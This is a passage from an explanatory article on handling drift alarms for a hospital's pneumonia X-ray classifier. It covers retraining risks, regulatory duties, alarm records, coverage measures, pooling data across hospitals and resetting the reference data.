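Human review is the natural first step because it protects patients while the investigation continues. Reviewing 60 portable X-rays a day at five minutes each takes five hours, so the hospital can probably keep it up only for a while. The hospital also has to check that the review works. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, questioned how much protection a nominal review provides. If a clinician only glances at an X-ray, the hospital doesn't know how often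 the review catches a serious error. It could find out by having a second expert read a random sample of the reviewed images.

Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities but normally keeps patients in the same order, so it can't help a classifier that can no longer detect pneumonia. It suits cases like the early months of Kopanitsa's intensive care model, whose predictions became too extreme while its AUC hardly moved.

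The choice of response also depends on how long a change lasts and whether it recurs. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues suggest bringing back an earlier version of the model for a recurring change, such as a season, retraining after an abrupt and lasting change, and temporarily using a simpler model during a brief disturbance.

### The risk of retraining on every alarm

Automatic retraining involves no diagnosis, so it also happens after harmless alarms. In the earlier example with assumed rates, the hospital had about 15 alarm weeks a year, nearly all harmless. Panda and colleagues point out that retraining after a benign shift is an unnecessary cost. It is also a risk, since each new model can be worse than the old one. If 5% of retrained models are worse and still pass the hospital's tests, retraining 15 times a year gives a 54% chance of installing at least one such model that year.

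The data used for retraining may be faulty or misleading. If an alarm comes from a fault in the pipeline, retraining fits the model to the faulty data, and the model will make errors once somebody repairs the pipeline. If treatment has prevented the predicted outcomes, recent labels can lead a retrained model to rate high-risk patients as low-risk.

Retraining can also improve a model's overall performance while making it worse for some people. Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicts public health insurance, which they trained on people in Nebraska and applied in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.730, but the retrained model's AUC in one subgroup was only 0.418, worse than guessing. An update limited to the affected subgroup and variables reached 0.748 overall and 0.664 in the subgroup that general retraining had harmed. The subgroup estimates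 are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.246 to 0.592 and 0.468 to 0.836, but they are a good reason to test a retrained model on subgroups before deploying it.

A remedy may stop a detector's alarms without improving the model's predictions. Cai and colleagues examined a training method that makes a network's features look alike in old and new satellite images. It reduced the performance loss due to changed features but increased the loss due to a changed relation between features and labels, and accuracy on the new images was no better. A detector running on those features would have less shift to detect, even though the model still failed.

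Every retraining also changes the system that the hospital monitors. The hospital calibrated its thresholds and label-free estimates for the old model, so it has to calibrate them again. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists monitoring after such interventions as an open problem.

It is safer to test the retrained model before it replaces the old one. The hospital tests it on recent labelled images it was not trained on, on the old reference data, and on important subgroups. The hospital then runs the new model without showing its results to clinicians, and keeps the old version ready. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes a framework that weighs the downsides of retraining, alerting a person and rolling back. It includes a *canary* stage, in which a new model first handles only a small share of cases.

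### What practitioners report

Interviews suggest that diagnosis is mostly manual. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 people who work on models in banking, financial technology, industry and online retail. Teams in six sessions recorded statistics on their models' predictions, and teams in five recorded statistics on the inputs, such as the share of missing values. Teams in only two kept a map of how data flow from source to model, which people need to trace a fault to its origin.

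Outcomes were also difficult to use. Participants in four sessions described tracking them but found it hard to attribute a change in business results to a change in the model. In three sessions, participants described how the system's own actions hid the outcomes the team needed, much as treatment does in hospitals.

Alarms also create work. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, respondents reported extra workload, alert fatigue and difficulty setting alert thresholds. They wanted tools that recommend how to resolve a problem. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues cite two earlier interview studies in which on-call engineers, rather than automatic detectors, did most of the monitoring. These engineers often had not built the models and lacked the knowledge to judge an alarm.

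In healthcare, the more basic problem may be that nobody is responsible for this work. Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, mostly in the United States, and found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI, even at large academic centres. Almost all the experts knew that models degrade, and most could describe a failure, but nearly all of these failures were found by chance or through informal checks. One participant's team did set thresholds and tried retraining when a model crossed them. The researchers argue that hospitals may even have a reason not to look for failures, since they are not always liable for harm they did not know about.

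This is a small sample of people with an interest in the subject, so it can't show how common the problem is. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives some idea, using a national sample of US hospitals. In that sample, 58.1% monitored AI after installing it in 2024, and most of those hospitals had no continuous drift detection.

### Legal duties

Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it, must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Under Article 26, the hospital, as the deployer, must monitor the system according to the instructions for use. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

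These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Separate EU rules already require medical device makers to monitor their products after sale.

Article 72 does not prescribe a shift detector. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes one way to comply, which combines technical signs, such as input drift, with clinical ones, such as missed diagnoses and how often doctors override the system. It also advises providers and hospitals to divide monitoring between them in their contracts. Otherwise, a hospital may expect the provider to investigate an alarm that the provider never receives.

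In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The plan describes future changes to the device, how the manufacturer will test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes, which can include retraining, without a new application. The plan does not authorise a hospital to retrain a classifier it has bought, so the hospital can usually only restrict the classifier's use, switch it off or report the problem.

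The FDA is still working out how to assess AI devices in use. In 2025, it asked for comments on how to measure their real-world performance and manage drift, but this created no new duties. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI. According to the National Law Review, the paper also imposes no requirements, but it discusses whether manufacturers should repeat performance tests and review samples of real responses.

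Comparing a classifier's performance across hospitals could help find the cause of an alarm, because a fault in one hospital's data should affect only that hospital, while a faulty software update should affect many. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices, of which the FDA has authorised more than 1,600. ECRI will analyse 12 months of performance data from US hospitals, publish the results in an online monitoring tool, and test some devices itself. If the project succeeds, it could let hospitals make this comparison, but it cannot do so yet because ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027.

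### A model alarm record

To keep a written record, the hospital has to state what an alarm was based on and who decided what to do. It can write part of this record before any alarm. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues propose that experts describe likely events in advance, including how each would change the inputs, how long it would last and how to respond. For the X-ray hospital, the arrival of new portable machines would be an obvious entry.

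Health Data Management adds that somebody must have the authority to override a device immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to decide when it is safe to use again. These may be different people, so the record should name each one.

The example below assumes that the new machines caused the alarm, and it uses the 100 labels from the earlier section on targeted labelling.

| Entry | Example |
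|---|---|
| Model and date | Pneumonia classifier, current version, Tuesday |
| What the detector compared | 200 X-rays from Tuesday with 5,000 reference X-rays, one per patient, on 14 features |
| Threshold | A gap of 0.15 on any feature, set for about one false alarm a year |
| Result | A gap of 0.25 on a feature that separates portable from fixed scanners |
| Known blind spots | Changes in diagnoses that leave the images the same; a rise in portable images to 17% or less |
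| Causes checked | No missing data; stored images give the same outputs as before; portable images rose from 2 to 52 a day outside intensive care; radiology confirms new machines |
| Labels checked | 50 random portable images with 15 errors, 50 random others with 5; experts did not see the classifier's answers |
| Estimated performance | Accuracy 84%, with a 95% range of about 77% to 91%, against a minimum of 85%; too few pneumonias to estimate sensitivity |
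| Interpretation | Portable images are more common, with no sign that the classifier has become worse on them; the overall loss may exceed the tolerance |
| Decision | A radiologist reads every portable image without relying on the classifier; use continues for fixed scanners; no retraining |
| Persons responsible | Head of radiology for the restriction; clinical safety officer for lifting it |
| Next review | In seven days, after 100 more labels, and again when the final diagnoses arrive |

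## Using audit results to improve training data coverage

By the end of the alarm record, a radiologist is reading every portable image, which takes about five hours a day. A better long-term solution is a classifier that handles portable images well, and the obvious way to get one is to train on more of them.

Wider training data coverage can prevent some failures. Auditing, which here means running detectors and checking predictions against labels, finds some of the failures that remain. Even a classifier with excellent coverage needs auditing, because developers can't collect images of a disease that doesn't exist yet, and varied training data won't stop a software update from changing the units of a laboratory test. An audit can also show the hospital which images to collect, but it doesn't improve the classifier by itself.

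### What new portable images would change

Suppose the classifier's error rate is 9% on fixed-scanner images and 29% on portable ones. As Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write it, the total error $R$ is an average of the group errors $R_g$, weighted by each group's share $\gamma_g$ of the images in use:

$$R = \sum_g \gamma_g R_g$$

| Portable share | Error on portable images | Errors a day in 200 images | Total error |
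|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 20 | 10% |
| 30% | 29% | 30 | 15% |
| 30%, after retraining | 14% | 21 | 10.5% |

New training data that cut the portable error to 14% would therefore remove almost all of the increase. If the developer had trained on such data from the start, the total error would have risen only from 9.25% to 10.5% when the new machines arrived.

A detector that compares images would not detect this improvement. Retraining changes the classifier but not the images, so a feature that separates the two scanner types still has a gap of 0.25 between the old reference data and the new window. If the hospital replaces the reference data with recent images, the gap disappears, whether or not anyone has retrained the classifier.

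| Classifier | Reference data | Detector | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old, 5% portable | Fires | 15% |
| Retrained | Old, 5% portable | Fires | 10.5% |
| Old | New, 30% portable | Silent | 15% |
| Retrained | New, 30% portable | Silent | 10.5% |

Only labels can distinguish the 15% rows from the 10.5% rows.

### Three ways to measure coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the number of training images in each subgroup. This count is easy to check and explain, but it works only for recorded attributes. It also doesn't show how many images are enough, since 500 may be plenty for one subgroup and far too few for another.

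Counts of single attributes can hide missing combinations. The training data might include many portable images and many patients from ordinary wards, but no portable images from ordinary wards. *Combinatorial coverage* measures this as the share of possible combinations that appear in the training data:

$$C_t = \frac{\text{combinations of } t \text{ attribute values found in the training data}}{\text{possible combinations of } t \text{ attribute values}}$$

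Two scanner types, two kinds of ward, three age groups and two sexes give 30 possible pairs of values. If only the pair "portable, ordinary ward" is missing, $C_2$ is 29/30, or 97%. But on the day of the alarm, 52 of the 200 images were portable images from ordinary wards, so coverage weighted by how often each combination occurs in use was only 74%.

The measure also counts a combination as covered even if the data has only one example of it. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes, and twenty yes-or-no attributes give 9,120 three-way combinations. Many of the missing combinations will be rare or impossible, so a hospital should look first at the missing ones that are common among its own patients.

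The third measure needs no recorded attributes. It is the distance from a new image $x$ to the nearest training image $x_i$, based on a network's internal features $h$:

$$d(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - h(x_i) \rVert$$

The hospital can find the distance from the nearest training image within which 95% of normal held-out images lie, then calculate the share of new images within it. This can reveal an unfamiliar kind of image that no one thought to record. But the result depends on the network's features. If these are similar for dogs and cats, as in the example from Li, Lu and colleagues, a dog will seem well covered by training images of cats. An image also counts as covered if it is close to a single training image, even one with the wrong label. And the hospital needs the training images or their features, which the seller of a classifier may not provide.

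None of these measures includes error rates. A group can have a high error rate despite good coverage because its cases are difficult, or a low error rate even though it is rare in the training data.

### Whether more data can close the gap

More data from old conditions can't correct for concept shift. In the earlier example, a patient whose X-ray showed a certain shadow had a 53% probability of pneumonia. Suppose doctors adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia and the probability falls to 30%. A network trained on more old images will estimate the 53% more precisely, although the correct probability is now 30%.

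Mixing old and new images may not help much either. With 10,000 old images that show the shadow and 500 new ones, the pooled share with pneumonia is

$$\frac{0.53 \times 10{,}000 + 0.30 \times 500}{10{,}500} \approx 52\%$$

The 500 new images alone would give about 30%, with a 95% margin of four percentage points. The hospital therefore needs labels made under the new definition, and it also has to relabel the old images, give them less weight or leave them out. All three coverage measures would fail to detect this problem, because the images have not changed.

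Sometimes the inputs lack information that the classifier needs. Cai and colleagues improved the employment model's performance in Maryland by adding education to its inputs, without using any data from Maryland. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) collects medical examples of the same idea. In six selected comparisons, models that used only clinical records scored between about 0.75 and 0.83, and models with an additional kind of data, such as images or genetic tests, scored between 0.83 and 0.90. These comparisons come from studies with different patients and methods, so they don't show how much an extra measurement adds. The paper's more cautious principle is that a new kind of data helps if it changes the decision for some patients.

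If neither problem applies, the question is whether the classifier needs examples from this group in particular. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, suggest that before collecting data, a developer can measure how differently a trained network represents two groups of patients with the same diagnosis. They use the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any set of feature values. It is 0 if the network's representations of the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

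Suppose this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each diagnosis, and two classifiers use the same features but learned from different mixes of the groups. Alloula and colleagues prove that their accuracies on group $a$ can differ only by

$$|\text{Acc}'_a - \text{Acc}''_a| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

where the last term is the difference in overall accuracy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and overall accuracy differs by half a percentage point, changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2.5 points. A large distance doesn't prove that more data will help, but in the experiments the two generally went together.

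In one study, researchers trained a network on a random sample, then fine-tuned it on 11 datasets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100%. A network for detecting fluid around the lungs did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A network for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none of them. Neither rarity in the original training data nor poor initial performance reliably predicted which groups would benefit.

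Balancing the data by X-ray view or type of procedure raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points in two large networks pretrained on radiology images, but balancing by sex or ethnicity had little effect. Scanner type is also a property of the image, so portable images are a reasonable candidate for collection. The hospital should still run the check on its own network. It needs a fair number of images because small samples make groups look more separate than they are. Alloula and colleagues also warn against using the method as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups. They changed the mix within a fixed total and did not test adding images to an existing dataset.

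### Gains from adding an under-represented group

Rolf and colleagues model a group's error as

$$R_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the total number. The first term shrinks with more data from the group, and the second shrinks with more data of any kind. The last term, $\delta_g$, is the error that remains however much data the developer adds. The exponents $p$ and $q$ determine how quickly the gains diminish.

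Suppose the X-ray classifier was trained on 500 portable images, the lowest achievable error on such images is 9%, and images from fixed scanners don't help with portable ones. To cut the portable error from 29% to 14%, the error above 9% must fall to a quarter of its size, from 20 points to 5. With $p = 0.5$, this takes 16 times as many portable images, or 8,000. At 60 a day, the hospital would collect the additional 7,500 in about four months.

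The number of images needed depends heavily on the exponent $p$. Fitted values of $p$ were close to 0.5 for a set of small photographs, but only 0.2 for skin images from patients aged 55 or over, where the researchers measured error as 1 minus AUC. With $p = 0.2$, the hospital would need about 1,000 times as many portable images, which would take more than 20 years to collect.

The hospital or developer can get an early indication of whether more portable images would help by retraining with half of the existing ones. In the example with $p = 0.5$, the portable error would rise from 29% to about 37%. If the error rises only to 30%, more images of the same kind will probably help very little.

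The model also suggests how to divide a fixed number of training images. If $p$ is the same for every group, the share that minimises total error is

$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_{g'}(\gamma_{g'}\sigma_{g'}^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and equal $\sigma_g$, portable images should make up 36% of the training data when they are 30% of the images in use. When they were only 5% of the images in use, the best share was 12%. Even a developer who cares only about total error has a reason to over-represent small groups, because the first few hundred examples of a small group improve the classifier more than the next few hundred of a common one.

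The experiments partly support this. Rolf and colleagues varied the mix of two groups in five datasets while keeping the total size fixed. Total error rose sharply in the photographs when animals made up less than 10% of the training data, and in the skin images when older patients made up less than 20%. In the other three datasets (book reviews, course records and census data), total error depended much less on the mix, though errors within each group could still change considerably. The fitted exponents often differed between groups, contrary to the assumption behind the formula for the best share.

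Giving existing examples more weight is cheaper than collecting new ones. If portable images are 5% of the training data and 30% of use, each one gets a weight of 6 and each fixed-scanner image a weight of about 0.74, but the network still trains on the same images. Reweighting helped most in the image datasets when one group was very rare, though less than a better mix of real examples did. It had little effect on the course and census data and increased the error on the book reviews.

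The researchers also tested whether a small first sample can guide later collection. They drew 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, fitted the model, and chose the mix with the lowest predicted error for the worse-off genre. That mix gave the worse-off genre a lower error than either equal shares or population shares did, without raising total error. But for a new dataset eight times as large as the first sample, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost 0% to 82% across ten repetitions. A hospital would do better to collect in stages and refit the model after each one than to plan a 7,500-image collection from a single small sample.

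### Losses from adding other hospitals

Four months is a long time to wait, so the hospital may want to use portable images from elsewhere. Zech and colleagues found that training on data from two hospital systems improved average performance on a test set drawn from both. Later studies show that adding outside data can fail to improve performance.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined four public chest X-ray collections in pairs. For nine diagnostic labels, they compared a network trained on one collection with a network trained on two, and tested each on images from both collections. They split the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the patient had the finding, and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second collection lowered that accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though some of the test images came from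 the same hospital as the added data.

The researchers attribute most of this to a shortcut. Pneumonia appeared on 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. A network trained on both can lower its error by recognising the hospital and predicting pneumonia less often for the one where it is rarer. It then misses more pneumonia cases there and raises more false alarms at the other hospital. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups where this shortcut gives the right answer and fell in the others. Networks could easily learn the shortcut, since an 8-by-8-pixel square from the centre of an X-ray was enough to identify which of the four collections it came from 73% of the time.

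Part of the loss may come from the decision threshold rather than a poorer ability to recognise disease. These networks already misclassified most images in the worst group for pneumonia, where median accuracy was only 16%. A hospital that adjusts its threshold after training might see a smaller loss.

Balancing the data can weaken the shortcut. Compton and colleagues removed images without the finding from the collection where it was rarer, until it was equally common in both. This improved the two-hospital network in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had hurt, and in 33 of them the balanced network beat the single-hospital one. But balancing discards data. If one hospital supplies 10,000 images with a prevalence of 10% and the other has a prevalence of 30%, balancing removes about 6,700 of the first hospital's images. In the 61 cases where adding a hospital had helped, balancing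 made the result worse in 26.

Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme version of this problem in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*. They trained a classifier on mammograms from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, where suspicious findings are rare, then added abnormal images from two outside collections, but no normal ones. AUC on the Newfoundland test images fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. Every outside image in the training set was abnormal, so the classifier could use an image's origin as a shortcut to its label. A separate network could identify an image's collection almost perfectly, even after identical preprocessing. A hospital would create the same shortcut if all the portable images it borrowed showed pneumonia.

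This also explains an apparent exception in the work of Rolf and colleagues. Their skin images came from several studies. The largest supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images and contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out of training raised AUC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

Adding data from another source can improve a model. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained models to predict death in intensive care at 12 US hospitals, with 1,500 patients from each. When they added a second hospital's patients to the training data, the change in AUC at the first hospital ranged from a small loss to a gain of 0.08. To choose which hospital to add, they trained a simple domain classifier to tell a candidate hospital's patients from the target hospital's. They used its average score on the candidate's patients to measure how different the hospitals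 were, with scores near 0.5 for similar hospitals and near 1 for very different ones.

At one hospital, adding training data from the three most similar hospitals raised AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Differences in demographics and death rates did not significantly predict how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another. The score did, but it explained only about 9% of the variation (correlation −0.30). Adding data from the most similar hospitals also did not reliably help the worst subgroup. Accuracy in that subgroup rose from 58% to 83% at one hospital and fell from 75% to 50% at another, though some of these groups were very small.

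The X-ray hospital should use its own new images as the target and look for portable images that resemble them. Images that resemble its old reference data would add more of what the classifier has already learned.

More recent results are also mixed:

- *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) tested networks on a dataset they had not trained on. Training on two other datasets gave an AUC 0.048 below that of the better single dataset. On one of the test datasets, every approach was close to guessing.
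- *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) used critical-care records from three health systems. Learning from several systems helped most clearly when local data were limited.
- *LF2L* (2026) added US registry data to Taiwanese records to predict second cancers in lung cancer survivors. A method designed for datasets with different variables raised AUPRC from 0.100 to 0.119, but the gain in AUC, from 0.720 to 0.733, was not statistically significant.

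Outside data therefore seem most worth trying when a hospital has few cases of its own and can find a source with similar patients, similar labels and both outcomes. The hospital should still compare the new classifier with one trained only on its own data. It should do this at every site that will use the new classifier, because more community data made a model worse at academic hospitals in the Toronto study by Subasri and colleagues.

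### From an audit finding to a retrained classifier

A hospital or developer can go from an audit finding to a retrained classifier in six steps.

1. Confirm the gap with labels for new, randomly chosen images from the group.
2. Decide whether more data can close it. Rule out data faults, concept shift and missing inputs before paying for new images.
3. Define the group by a rule, such as "portable images from ordinary wards", and sample at random within it.
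4. Set some patients aside for testing, then retrain on the rest together with the old training data that are still valid.
5. Test the old and new classifiers on the same images, separately for the new group and the groups that already worked.
6. If the new classifier passes, choose new reference data and a new alarm threshold.

In the third step, the images that the detector flagged may be a poor choice, even though the hospital already has a list of them. The detector selects images for being unusual, so they may not be typical of the group. Suppose 6 of the day's 60 portable images show pneumonia, a prevalence of 10%. The detector flags the 20 most unusual images, which include 4 of the 6 with pneumonia because very ill patients are harder to position. The prevalence in the flagged sample is then 20%.

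A network trained on such samples can learn that portable images are more likely to show pneumonia, which is the shortcut that balancing is meant to remove. If it fully learns the wrong prevalence, it will multiply the odds of pneumonia for every portable image by 2.25, and a patient with a true risk of 10% will get a prediction of 20%. Collecting only images that the classifier got wrong, or only images from patients with confirmed diagnoses, distorts the sample in similar ways.

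A random sample avoids this, but it should cover several weeks so that it doesn't depend on one ward or operator. If the hospital wants extra pneumonia cases, it can oversample them by the same factor among portable and fixed-scanner images. It should also label some random images from outside the group, because if it selects all new training data with the detector, it will never collect examples of problems the detector misses.

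Testing on the new group takes fewer labels than testing overall. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 50 random portable images are enough to distinguish a 14% error rate from the old 29%, while showing that total error has fallen from 15% to 10.5% takes about 350 images.

Total error can fall while one group's results get worse. With the portable error down to 14%, the total would stay below 15% even if fixed-scanner error rose from 9% to 15%. Patients imaged on fixed scanners would then be worse off because of a change meant to help others. Detecting a rise from 9% to 12% takes about 620 labelled fixed-scanner images, so checking the old groups can require far more work than confirming the improvement in the new one. The hospital also has to check sensitivity in both groups.

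### Resetting the reference data

Changing the reference data is the easiest way to stop an alarm, so the hospital should do it only after using labels to confirm that the classifier works under the new conditions. The new reference data, like the old, will then represent conditions under which the hospital has validated the classifier.

The new reference images, like the old ones, must not come from the training data. At 200 images a day, collecting 5,000 takes 25 days, and their labels take another three weeks. Until then, the hospital can keep the old reference, accept that the detector will fire every day because of the portable images, and rely on labels for randomly chosen images to find other problems. It could also test portable and fixed-scanner images separately, each against old images of the same type. The change in mix would then no longer trigger an alarm, but the tests could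 still detect a change within either type. The old reference contains only about 250 portable images, so the test on portable images will have less power.

If the detector runs on the classifier's outputs or internal features, the hospital must recompute the reference values with the retrained network. Otherwise, the detector would compare the old network's values with the new network's and could fire on identical images. The hospital must also recalibrate the alarm threshold using data from normal days under the new conditions.

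A new reference also changes which events set off an alarm. If the portable machines break down and their share falls back to 5%, the detector will fire because the gap is again 0.25. But the retrained classifier handles both kinds of image, and its total error would fall from 10.5% to 9.25%. The reference data reflect the usual mix of patients and images, while the training data can cover a much wider range of both. An alarm about a familiar group becoming more or less common is therefore less worrying than one about images unlike anything in the training data.

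Repeated resets can hide slow changes, just as a moving reference does. The hospital can catch these changes by keeping the original reference and comparing new data with it once or twice a year. It should also record the date of every reset and the labels that justified it.
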